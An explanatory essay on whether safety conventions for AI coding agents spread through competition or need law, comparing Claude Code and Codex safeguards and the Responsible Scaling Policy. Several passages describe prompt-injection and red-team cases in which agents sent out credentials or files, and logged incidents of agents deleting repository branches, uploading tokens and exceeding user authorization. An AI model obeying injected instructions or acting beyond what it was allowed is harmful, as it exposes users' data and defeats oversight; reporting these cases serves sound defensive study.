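# When a first mover's safety conventions for AI agents spread across an industry

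## Agent tools, their safety conventions and the idea of a race to the top

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company database. A coding agent reads a software project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and continues until the task looks done. These abilities also let it do damage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal log of such incidents. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its agents have deleted branches of a remote code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a production database.

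Makers of agents build in ways to limit or oversee them, such as asking the user before running a command. A safety convention is a recurring method of this kind that several makers could share. Some AI developers, including Anthropic, argue that a safety-minded company should build agent products early because rivals will then copy its conventions. Whether rivals copy a convention depends not only on its merit but also on whether buyers can see it, how much it costs to copy, whether large customers or regulators ask for it, and whether users find it so tiresome that a competitor gains by leaving it out.

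The conventions are mostly in the harness, the software around a model that turns it into an agent. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and divides the harness into seven parts. One part covers safety and permissions, and determines which actions the agent may take freely, which need approval first and which are forbidden. The size of this part varies widely. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool of about 100 lines, only limits cost and the number of steps. OpenAI's Codex has written rules, a second model that reviews requests, and isolation on three operating systems. Yet Mini-SWE-Agent's reported scores on a standard test of software repair fall in the same range as those of far larger systems. The comparison is loose, since the scores come from different models and dates, but it suggests that a maker can leave out most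 of the safety features and still have an agent that works.

### Fixing a failing test

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the test and the code it checks, edits a line, and runs the test suite. The suite stops because a software package is missing, so the agent tries to download it.

The oldest safeguard in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the permission prompt, which stops the agent until the user allows or refuses an action. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the agent could read without approval at launch, but needed it to write, run commands or use the network. Our developer would face separate prompts for the edit, the test run and the download. Each is easy to answer, but over a working day they add up, and people begin to approve without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's usage data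 showed that users approved roughly 93% of prompts. Most requests are presumably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic also found that attention fell as the number of prompts grew.

A sandbox, by contrast, is a technical boundary on the files and network addresses an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. With Claude Code's sandbox on, the operating system lets the test command, and every process it starts, write only in the project folder and a few other permitted places. The command can then run without approval, though a download from a new address still needs it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and network: an agent with free network access could send out the user's secret keys, and an agent with free access to files could break out of the sandbox and regain the network. Anthropic reported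 84% fewer permission prompts with the sandbox. However, Anthropic notes in its current documentation that the sandbox covers only shell commands, so if the agent edits the code with the built-in editing tool, the permission rules apply instead.

In automated review, a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Claude Code's version is called auto mode and Codex's is called Auto-review. In auto mode, the agent can read the test without review. It can also make the edit without review, because the developer can inspect and undo changes inside the project. The test command and the download go to the reviewing model unless the user has already approved such commands. A fast first stage decides only whether to block the action, and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, a slower second stage reasons about the case and can overturn the block. The reviewer receives the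 user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic's engineers removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and removed the contents of files the agent has read so that hostile instructions planted in them could not reach the reviewer. After a block, the agent looks for another approach. The user has to step in after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

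A log records the commands an agent ran so that somebody can inspect them later. It doesn't stop any of them, and it may not even reveal that something went wrong. Anthropic's engineers point out that if hidden instructions trick an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful and authorized request.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes, is the clearest reason to have more than one safeguard. If the missing package's instructions told the agent to post the project's passwords to an outside address, a permission prompt would help only if the developer noticed the odd request. An automated reviewer could flag the upload because nobody asked for it. A sandbox would block the connection unless the address was on its approved list.

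The reviewer's reliance on the user's request is also a weakness. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, checking it against the user's wishes would not have revealed a problem, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack. But those limits can fail too. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had to allow traffic to Anthropic's servers, and outside researchers showed that an attacker could use this to move a user's files into the attacker's Anthropic account.

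Users can also switch the checks off. Claude Code has a bypass mode that lets the agent act without permission checks, and Anthropic named the command for it "dangerously-skip-permissions". Codex has a comparable setting, Full Access, which OpenAI describes as removing both the sandbox and the approval questions.

### The Model Context Protocol

If the developer's bug report is in a company's issue tracker rather than in the project's files, the agent needs a connection to that tracker to fetch it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for such connections. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented it as a replacement for the separate connectors developers had been writing for each data source. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as "look up a ticket" or "close a ticket". An MCP application, such as Claude Code, is a program that lets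 a model use those tools; the specification calls it a host. The application gets the list of tools from the server, and the model picks one and fills in the details. The application then sends the tool call to the server and returns the server's answer to the model.

The maker of the host application, rather than the server's maker or the model, decides whether the user is asked before a tool call such as "close a ticket" runs. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the official description of the protocol's parts, gives the host responsibility for consent and authorization. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human be able to refuse tool calls, as did its first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), but it requires no particular way of asking. Two applications can therefore connect to the same server with quite different safeguards.

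### The main releases

The three largest AI labs released coding agents that run in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, within about four months of each other. Anthropic dates Claude Code to February 24, 2025. It called the tool a limited research preview in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* and promised to keep the user "in the loop at every step". OpenAI followed with Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex. OpenAI's *This week's launches* lists it, and Kahn (2025) reported the release on April 16 in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*. In June, Google announced an open-source agent with built-in MCP support (Mullen and Salva, 2025, *Gemini CLI*).

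The later milestones mostly concern safeguards. Anthropic introduced automated review in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) and made auto mode the default some months later (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

| Date | Release | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2024 | MCP | Anthropic |
| February 24, 2025 | Claude Code, as a limited research preview | Anthropic |
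| April 16, 2025 | Codex CLI | Kahn |
| June 25, 2025 | Gemini CLI | Mullen and Salva |
| October 2025 | Claude Code's sandbox, as a research preview | Anthropic |
| March 24, 2026 | Auto mode, as a research preview on the Team plan | Anthropic |
| July 10, 2026 | Auto mode for all Claude Code users | Anthropic |
| July 28, 2026 | Revised MCP specification | Model Context Protocol |
| August 14, 2026 | Auto mode as the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans | Anthropic |
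| October 22, 2026 | Announcement that auto mode will become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week | Anthropic |

### First movers and the race to the top

A race to the top is competition in which one company's safety practice pushes rivals to match or exceed it. The push can come from embarrassment, from customers who start to expect the feature, or from the first company giving its work away. Anthropic tried the last approach with its sandbox. It published the underlying code for anyone to use and said other AI companies should consider adopting it for their own agents.

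The first mover is the company that ships a given convention first, and that was not always Anthropic. Codex CLI was released with a sandbox, about six months before Claude Code had one. The programmer Willison read the code the day it was published and described it in *openai/codex* (2025). The instructions to the model described a sandboxed workspace, user approvals and session records that people could replay. Willison found the sandbox for macOS but no sign of one for other systems. By November, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described a Linux version as well, with outgoing network access off by default.

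Of these two products, Claude Code had permission prompts first and Codex CLI had a sandbox first, so each convention needs to be dated separately. If sandboxes spread because one company led, the leader in this pair was OpenAI, and a general claim that Anthropic entered early and others followed would obscure that. Showing a race to the top also requires evidence that the earlier release changed what the later company did. Dates alone can't show this. Both companies built their macOS sandboxes on Seatbelt, which Apple had already included in the operating system, so each could have arrived at the design independently.

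### Offered, default, effective

Rivals can adopt a safety feature at three levels, and a convention can spread at one level but not at another. A feature is *offered* when a user can turn it on. It is a *default* when it is on unless somebody switches it off. It is *effective* when it prevents harm in use.

Claude Code's sandbox, for example, is optional. Anthropic released it in October 2025, and the current documentation still describes it as off by default. On Windows, developers can use it only by running Claude Code inside a Linux layer. Even with the sandbox turned on, Claude Code by default runs commands without it if it cannot start. A company that wants to enforce the sandbox has to change that setting too.

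Auto mode reached the second level on August 14, 2026, for customers on the Pro, Max and Team plans, whose new sessions now start in it. Anthropic said in its release notes that users who had already chosen a default would keep it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch, and that defaults managed by an organization would not change. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in at launch.

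Codex reverses these defaults. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the agent runs in a sandbox with the network off by default. Auto-review is optional, so the user answers the prompts unless somebody changes the setting. Both products offer both conventions, but a developer who installs each one and changes nothing gets rather different protection.

The third level is the hardest to establish, as the permission prompt shows. The prompt was Claude Code's default from launch until August 2026, so it had fully succeeded by the first two measures. Anthropic then paid for a study in which 1,053 testers worked on coding tasks and, partway through, saw one permission prompt that displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5%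 after 50 or more prompts.

These people were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers guarding their own code may well do better. Anthropic also published the result while arguing for auto mode. Still, the gap is so large that real users would have to be far more careful to close it. Auto mode also misses some violations. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded what its user authorized, the reviewing model let 17% through, usually because it identified the danger but treated an earlier remark by the user as permission.

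## The view that competition spreads good safety features

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for a race to the top for years. In 2024, TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported his case that the way Anthropic competes in the market could start one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) gives his fullest account. It starts from the fact that many organizations can build powerful AI, so the size of the risk depends on how they build it. He argues that a company that builds carefully can lower the risk from everybody's models if the others copy what it does. The company can prove by its own conduct that careful development works, and then rely on "market-like forces" to bring other companies along. Amodei isn't calling for safe developers to outrun unsafe ones.

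In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged in September that commercial incentives can also drive a race to the bottom, and wrote that Anthropic aims to get AI companies to compete on safety. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values, with the comment that "the market agrees" about the need for secure systems.

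### From a useful product to a common rule

Anthropic's leaders have made the argument in pieces, over several years. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. A safety-minded company ships a product that people want, with safeguards built in.
2. Customers choose it, partly because of the safeguards.
3. Rivals lose customers, recruits or reputation until they match the safeguards.
4. Standards bodies or lawmakers turn the common practice into a rule, which also binds companies that felt no pressure to follow.

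A safe product puts pressure on competitors only if people use it, so it also has to be good. Amodei admits to a tension, because a leading company does more to raise other companies' safety standards but also speeds up the whole field by leading. He adds that the race to the top still works from behind, just less powerfully. The case for building agents early therefore depends on how much more influence a company gains by leading.

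Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argues that customers will reward safer AI. In *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, a WIRED report from December 2025, she compared them to car buyers, who may find a crash-test video shocking but will like a car more once they learn that the maker improved it after the test. She said companies that build their daily work around Claude know that it hallucinates less and avoids harmful content, so they have little reason to pick a competitor that scores lower. In her view, Anthropic is setting something like "minimum safety standards" through what it sells. But her examples are things customers want anyway, since a model that invents fewer facts is a better product. A permission prompt protects the customer but also interrupts the work, and her argument doesn't show which matters more to the person paying.

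Dario Amodei's most concrete evidence about how rivals come to match a practice is from hiring. When recruits tell him they joined because of some practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. He names neither the companies nor the practices, so outsiders can't check the claim, though it is plausible where labs compete for the same researchers. He makes a weaker claim about customers, saying that a similar dynamic "sometimes" exists among them. The customer claim matters more for agent tools, because a researcher might well choose an employer for its safety policy but probably not for the default setting of its sandbox. Agent features therefore have to spread mainly through customers, or because they take little effort to copy.

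Amodei also expects other companies to adopt safety techniques once their inventor has published them. Among agent tools, the obvious example is Anthropic's open-source sandbox. *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, a set of third-party notes on the engineer who created Claude Code, says Anthropic released the sandbox to raise the industry's baseline rather than keep an advantage.

Safety features could also spread through law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei considered existing transparency laws insufficient. He wanted the most advanced models to be rigorously tested and audited, as cars, aircraft and drugs are, and the government to be able to block models that fail. By November he had outlined principles for such a law, and Anthropic had begun to follow some of them voluntarily as a demonstration. For example, Anthropic committed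 on its own to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in late September, advocated similar steps for the industry. Anthropic's commitment and the accord came within weeks of each other, so their order alone is weak evidence that Anthropic's example influenced the industry.

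In an October reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei also listed nine decisions that hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February, for instance, but held back general release until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the list also includes support for California's AI safety law SB 53, strict biological safeguards and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. These sacrifices make it harder to dismiss the race to the top as a slogan, but they don't show what rivals changed in response, and evidence of that is needed to support the theory. None of the nine decisions is a safety convention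 for agent tools.

### Two claims about the market for agents

Anthropic (2026) applied the argument to agents in a March 9 submission to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that had asked for advice on securing them. Anthropic wrote that market incentives are "broadly aligned with improved security outcomes". It reasoned that big companies and firms in regulated sectors won't let agents into sensitive work without assurances of security and control over their data, so vendors are building both.

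Later in the same document, Anthropic discussed the outside tools and services that agents connect to through MCP and other routes. It wrote that the incentive structure there "rewards shipping fast and connecting broadly" and that the industry has no shared baseline for what counts as secure enough. According to Anthropic, the results include connections that pass unchecked outside content to the agent, settings that give the agent much more access than the job needs, and poor handling of credentials.

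Both statements can be true because they concern different sellers and buyers. A bank that buys coding agents has a security team and contracts, would bear much of the loss if an agent leaked its data, and can refuse to buy one. The maker of a small connector gains users by shipping early and linking to as many services as possible, and if the connector leaks something, other people bear most of the damage. Anthropic doesn't offer this explanation, but its wording is consistent with it, since it bases the optimistic claim on large and regulated buyers and limits the pessimistic one to the tool ecosystem.

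But the two markets overlap in a single product. The bank's agent is useful largely because it can reach the bank's tickets, mail and documents, and it may reach them through connectors built in a hurry. A security guarantee for the agent protects the buyer less if the buyer doesn't also control what the agent connects to. Anthropic's remedy is to have trusted parties vet connectors. It keeps a directory of reviewed connectors, lets users add others, and advises them to test any from outside the directory in a sandbox before using them with real data.

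Even if competition does spread safety features, they may not reach every user. A vendor can satisfy a bank with an administrator's setting that stays off for everybody else. The safeguard would then be available but not the default, and a freelance developer who never opens the settings would gain nothing. Anthropic also argues from what buyers need, and gives no sales figures or examples of lost contracts to show how often security decides a purchase.

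Anthropic also conceded in its submission that an agent which has to ask before each step saves little time, and that its user "might as well do the task directly". So the customers who are supposed to reward safeguards also have a reason to dislike the oldest one, asking for approval. Anthropic therefore favors checks that take less of the user's time. The agent can present a plan before it starts, or ask when it is unsure what the user wants. Claude stops with a question on 16.4% of turns in the hardest tasks, over twice as often as in the simplest ones. The sandbox also helps, by reducing the number of approval prompts. If enough safeguards can be redesigned this way, safety and convenience will no longer conflict, and competition can spread safeguards much more easily.

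The other passage is about agents that browse the web. Anthropic wants them to identify themselves to websites, but warned that if companies that manage web traffic use this identification to block agents or charge them, developers will have a reason to hide what their agents are. It called this outcome "a race to the bottom". Anthropic therefore accepts that competition can discourage a good practice. Whether competition encourages or discourages a practice depends on who sees it and how they respond.

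Anthropic asked CAISI for common ways to measure agent security, and preferred industry-led standards to technical mandates. The last step of the argument is therefore less strict for agents than for frontier models, for which Amodei wants binding law. As an example of how fast a standard can spread, Anthropic cited MCP, which much of the industry adopted within months. Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation, a neutral home for open-source projects, in late 2025.

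### The Responsible Scaling Policy as a precedent

Anthropic often cites its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, as evidence that rivals do follow. Here the race to the top concerns a company's policy rather than its product. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, defined levels 2 and 3 in detail, and left the higher ones largely open. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped the policy would discipline the company itself and also encourage rivals to introduce similar ones, which might then become voluntary standards or inform laws.

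Rivals published similar documents. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the outside research organization GovAI, confirms that Anthropic was the first company with a policy of this kind. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appeared in December 2023, about three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework appeared in May 2024, about eight months after it. Meta took 17 months, and the essay *Don’t rely on a race to the top* uses that delay to argue that the race, if there is one, is not very fast.

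Whether Anthropic caused any of this is less clear. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that shared regulatory pressure could also have produced similar frameworks. The dates lend him some support. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other developers promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and Meta published its framework that month. That deadline explains Meta's timing better than Anthropic's example does. Anthropic may still have influenced what governments asked for, since its policy already existed as a model. OpenAI's quick response is stronger evidence of direct imitation than Meta's framework.

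The link to law is stronger, though much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. In July 2025, Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. It wrote that the Code's mandatory Safety and Security Frameworks "build upon" its own policy. In 2026 it made the more modest claim that the principles behind the voluntary frameworks, including its own, had helped to inform early rules in the EU, California and New York. These rules require developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They are a success for the last step of the argument, and Anthropic described them as exactly what it had intended the policy to achieve. A few months later, however, Amodei called this kind of transparency rule insufficient.

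### The 2026 rewrite

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and published an assessment of the old one. Anthropic considered the level 3 safeguards a success. It had activated them in May 2025 at reasonable cost, and some other companies had built similar filters for content about biological weapons. The capability thresholds had worked less well because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Anthropic also said that the US federal government had moved slowly and that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the top standard for protecting a model from theft is "currently not possible".

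The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds risk reports on Anthropic's models every three to six months and a published roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the revised text, in which Anthropic promises to delay development as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

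This considerably weakens the precedent. In the theory, rivals follow the leader's restraint, but here the leader relaxed its own because its rivals showed too little. The promise to delay now applies while Anthropic is well ahead and can lapse when others catch up, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity defended the change by noting that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defends it as necessary flexibility. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and most of the Mythos delay came after the rewrite, so the company still showed restraint after weakening its promises. But a rival can copy a written commitment more easily than it can copy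 Anthropic's judgment about when to hold back. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, and hoped that others would adopt the new risk reports. It also worried that they would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### Why a policy is an imperfect guide to product features

A safety policy is cheap to copy at first, because a company can publish thresholds that its models haven't reached and pay for the safeguards later, if at all. The policy's readers are mostly regulators, journalists and prospective employees, and even they depend on the company to learn whether it complied. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished some safety evaluations three days late and left basic techniques out of others, which no customer would have noticed. A permission prompt, by contrast, interrupts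 the user the first time it appears, and a developer who finds it tiresome can switch it off or try another tool the same day. The spread of safety policies is therefore weak evidence about whether rivals will keep a feature that irritates people all day.

The strict biological filters are the part of the policy that users notice, and the evidence on whether competition spreads them is mixed. Some companies built similar filters. But Constantin reports Amodei as saying that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's are, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against the company.

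Agent tools have one advantage over the policy. If Anthropic pauses a dangerous model and a rival builds one anyway, the world may be little safer, which was the reasoning behind the looser pledge. A sandbox, however, protects its user's files even if no other company offers one, so the first mover can keep it as long as its own customers tolerate it.

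## The views that competition strips safety out, or that only rules can hold it

Pessimists doubt that customers will put up with safeguards for long. A permission prompt delays the user by a few seconds each time, so a rival that leaves it out can sell a faster agent. Each company may then drop the prompt for fear of losing customers, even if they would all prefer that everyone kept it.

### A two-company game

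Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, call this a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In their game, two companies each choose whether to "cooperate", by maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, or to "defect". The table below applies the game to a permission prompt, using invented payoffs where higher is better.

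| | B keeps the prompt | B drops the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the prompt** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A drops the prompt** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If both companies keep the prompt, they share the market and have few accidents. If only one drops it, that company takes customers from the other. If both drop it, they still share the market but have more accidents.

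Suppose A thinks B will keep the prompt with probability *p*. Keeping it is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* to A, and dropping it is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. Dropping it is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so A drops the prompt even if A is certain that B will keep it. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by both keeping the prompt.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust that the other company will cooperate, a larger gain when both do, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that defects alone, and a larger loss when both defect. With the payoffs above, trusting B to keep the prompt gives A no reason to keep it too. Suppose, though, that big customers refuse to buy agents without the prompt, so that dropping it alone brings in 2 instead of 4. A then does better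 to keep the prompt if it thinks B is more likely than not to keep it.

Suppose instead that customers prefer the agent with the prompt, so that a company gets 4 if it alone keeps the prompt and 1 if it alone drops it. Each company then does better by keeping the prompt, whatever its rival does, which is Dario Amodei's race to the top. Optimists and pessimists can therefore accept the same game and disagree only about what customers want.

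Askell and colleagues give reasons to expect competition to erode safety in AI. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that customers, courts and regulators make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures are weaker in AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is, and because much of the harm falls on other people. If a shop's agent leaks customer records, for example, it harms customers who didn't choose the agent.

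They also call their analysis deliberately pessimistic. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and mostly treat companies as caring only about profit. Companies that interact repeatedly can also reward cooperation and punish defection, which a one-round game leaves out. A maker of coding agents can change a default in its next update if a rival changes its own, so the table probably overstates the danger somewhat.

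### How far a race can push safety down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works safely, 1 − *e* if another team's AI does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

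In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that formula gives 1 or more. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* equal to 1, safety settles at one half and the chance of disaster is 50%, rising to 80% with five teams.

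Armstrong and colleagues describe the path to this point as a ratchet, in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others. They also found, to their surprise, that information about how good teams are at building AI can increase the risk. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if teams know their own capabilities, and stays at about 67% if they also know each other's. The model doesn't cover buyers comparing safety features, so it gives no reason to hide those features.

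The model also has a single prize and no customers, whereas agent makers sell subscriptions month after month and a typical accident hurts one customer. It therefore applies better to a race for a decisive technology than to the choice of default settings for a coding tool.

Experimental evidence is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race in pairs. A safe move took a player forward 1 step. An unsafe move took the player forward 1.5 steps and earned more immediately, but raised that player's risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. They had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Attitudes to risk didn't predict unsafe choices.

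Exploratory analysis then showed that players chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had done so, and also when they were behind, which fits the ratchet. But a safe move by the opponent made a switch back to safety more likely, so the leader's example seems to encourage safe moves as well as unsafe ones. The game had no customers, so it can't show which of the two a market would favor.

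In March 2026, shortly after Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, Future of Life Institute founder Max Tegmark told Axios that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case because it had talked most about safety. In the same report, Axios described how a rival can profit from another company's restraint. Anthropic had refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, though it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. But Anthropic's refusal apparently won it many other customers, as it rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days.

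Tegmark also blamed the companies for the race itself. He argued that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

### The case for binding rules

On one view, a first mover can start a safety norm, but companies will abandon it when it becomes expensive unless law, liability or a standard with real tests holds them to it. In the game above, suppose a company that drops the prompt expects to pay 2 in fines or damages. Dropping it alone then yields 2 instead of 4, and if both companies drop it, each gets 0. Keeping the prompt is now better by 1 whatever the rival does, so neither company has to trust the other or hope that customers care.

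Supporters of this view point to voluntary limits that companies have already loosened. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that some AI companies now pursue military work they once broadly prohibited. Among older industries, according to Askell and colleagues, observers generally consider self-regulation in US nuclear power more successful than the chemical industry's program, Responsible Care. One possible reason is that the nuclear program has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose meaningful penalties.

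Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar argument against Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn the same, the company's own backers will be paying them. Karpf is writing about the oversight of frontier models, but a safety certificate for agent tools would have the same weakness if the vendor chose and paid the certifier.

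Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that even a binding law can leave the important choices to industry. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists possible safeguards for agents, including ways to identify them and tools to monitor incidents, but it requires none of them and lets each provider decide what is suitable. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this discretion, together with industry's large role in writing technical standards, could weaken the limits on agents. Companies can also lobby against stricter rules. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses tech companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

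Liability would give courts a larger role. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard", under which a developer has taken reasonable care if the agent's interface and architecture enforce safeguards such as confirmation before certain actions. It focuses on design because, it argues, most judges and juries lack the expertise to assess a model's outputs. It treats Codex's sandbox, network controls and approval policies as partial examples. For agents that work for long periods, it argues that one permission prompt at setup does little, and that they also need logs that let someone reconstruct what went wrong.

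The proposal would give companies a reason to keep a safeguard that users dislike. But a court that checked only whether a prompt existed would also approve one that users click through, as most testers did in Anthropic's study.

A standard with tests could close that gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, explains that legislatures could give companies certified against a recognized standard a legal defense. Insurers would welcome the certainty, because one ruling can change the risk of every policy they have sold. Without such a law, certification would rarely decide an American negligence case by itself, because courts weigh the cost of a further precaution against its benefit.

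*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that rigorous and reproducible standards for auditing agents don't exist yet. It also sees a gap in civil liability since the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a separate EU directive, due to enter national law by December 2026, makes software producers strictly liable for defects.

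### The risk of fixing a poor design in place

The usual reply is that lawmakers may act before anyone knows which safeguards work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Laws written then could have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and missed the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency rules first. Amodei now considers the risks of frontier models clear enough to justify mandatory testing.

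Agent safeguards may still be at the earlier stage. If a law passed in early 2025 had required a human to approve every command, it would have preserved the permission prompt and hindered automated review, which did much better in Anthropic's study.

The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", using a stop button or something similar. Many agents are not classed as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the EU wrote the Act before agents came into wide use. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it, and there may be no safe state to return to once an agent has done something irreversible. The Act also requires providers to design for oversight but places few duties on the companies that deploy the system to carry it out, so a required safeguard may go unused.

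*Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges that a premature standard could become "compliance theater" or be easy to game. It describes a middle way in which governments issue revocable licenses to private bodies, which audit AI products against standards they write themselves. The standards could then change without a new law. A rule could also require a result, such as stopping a given share of dangerous commands in a test, and leave the design to the company. The reply is therefore strong against laws that name a particular mechanism but much weaker against liability or rules about results, though the latter must wait until good tests exist.

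### Does early entry speed up the race?

Another objection is that the first mover shouldn't enter at all, because it needs a popular product to set norms, and a popular product gives its rivals a reason to hurry. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually raises the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources toward speed. Speed matters because, as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues, each stage of AI development needs enough time to make the next one safe, even if AI systems do most of the safety work.

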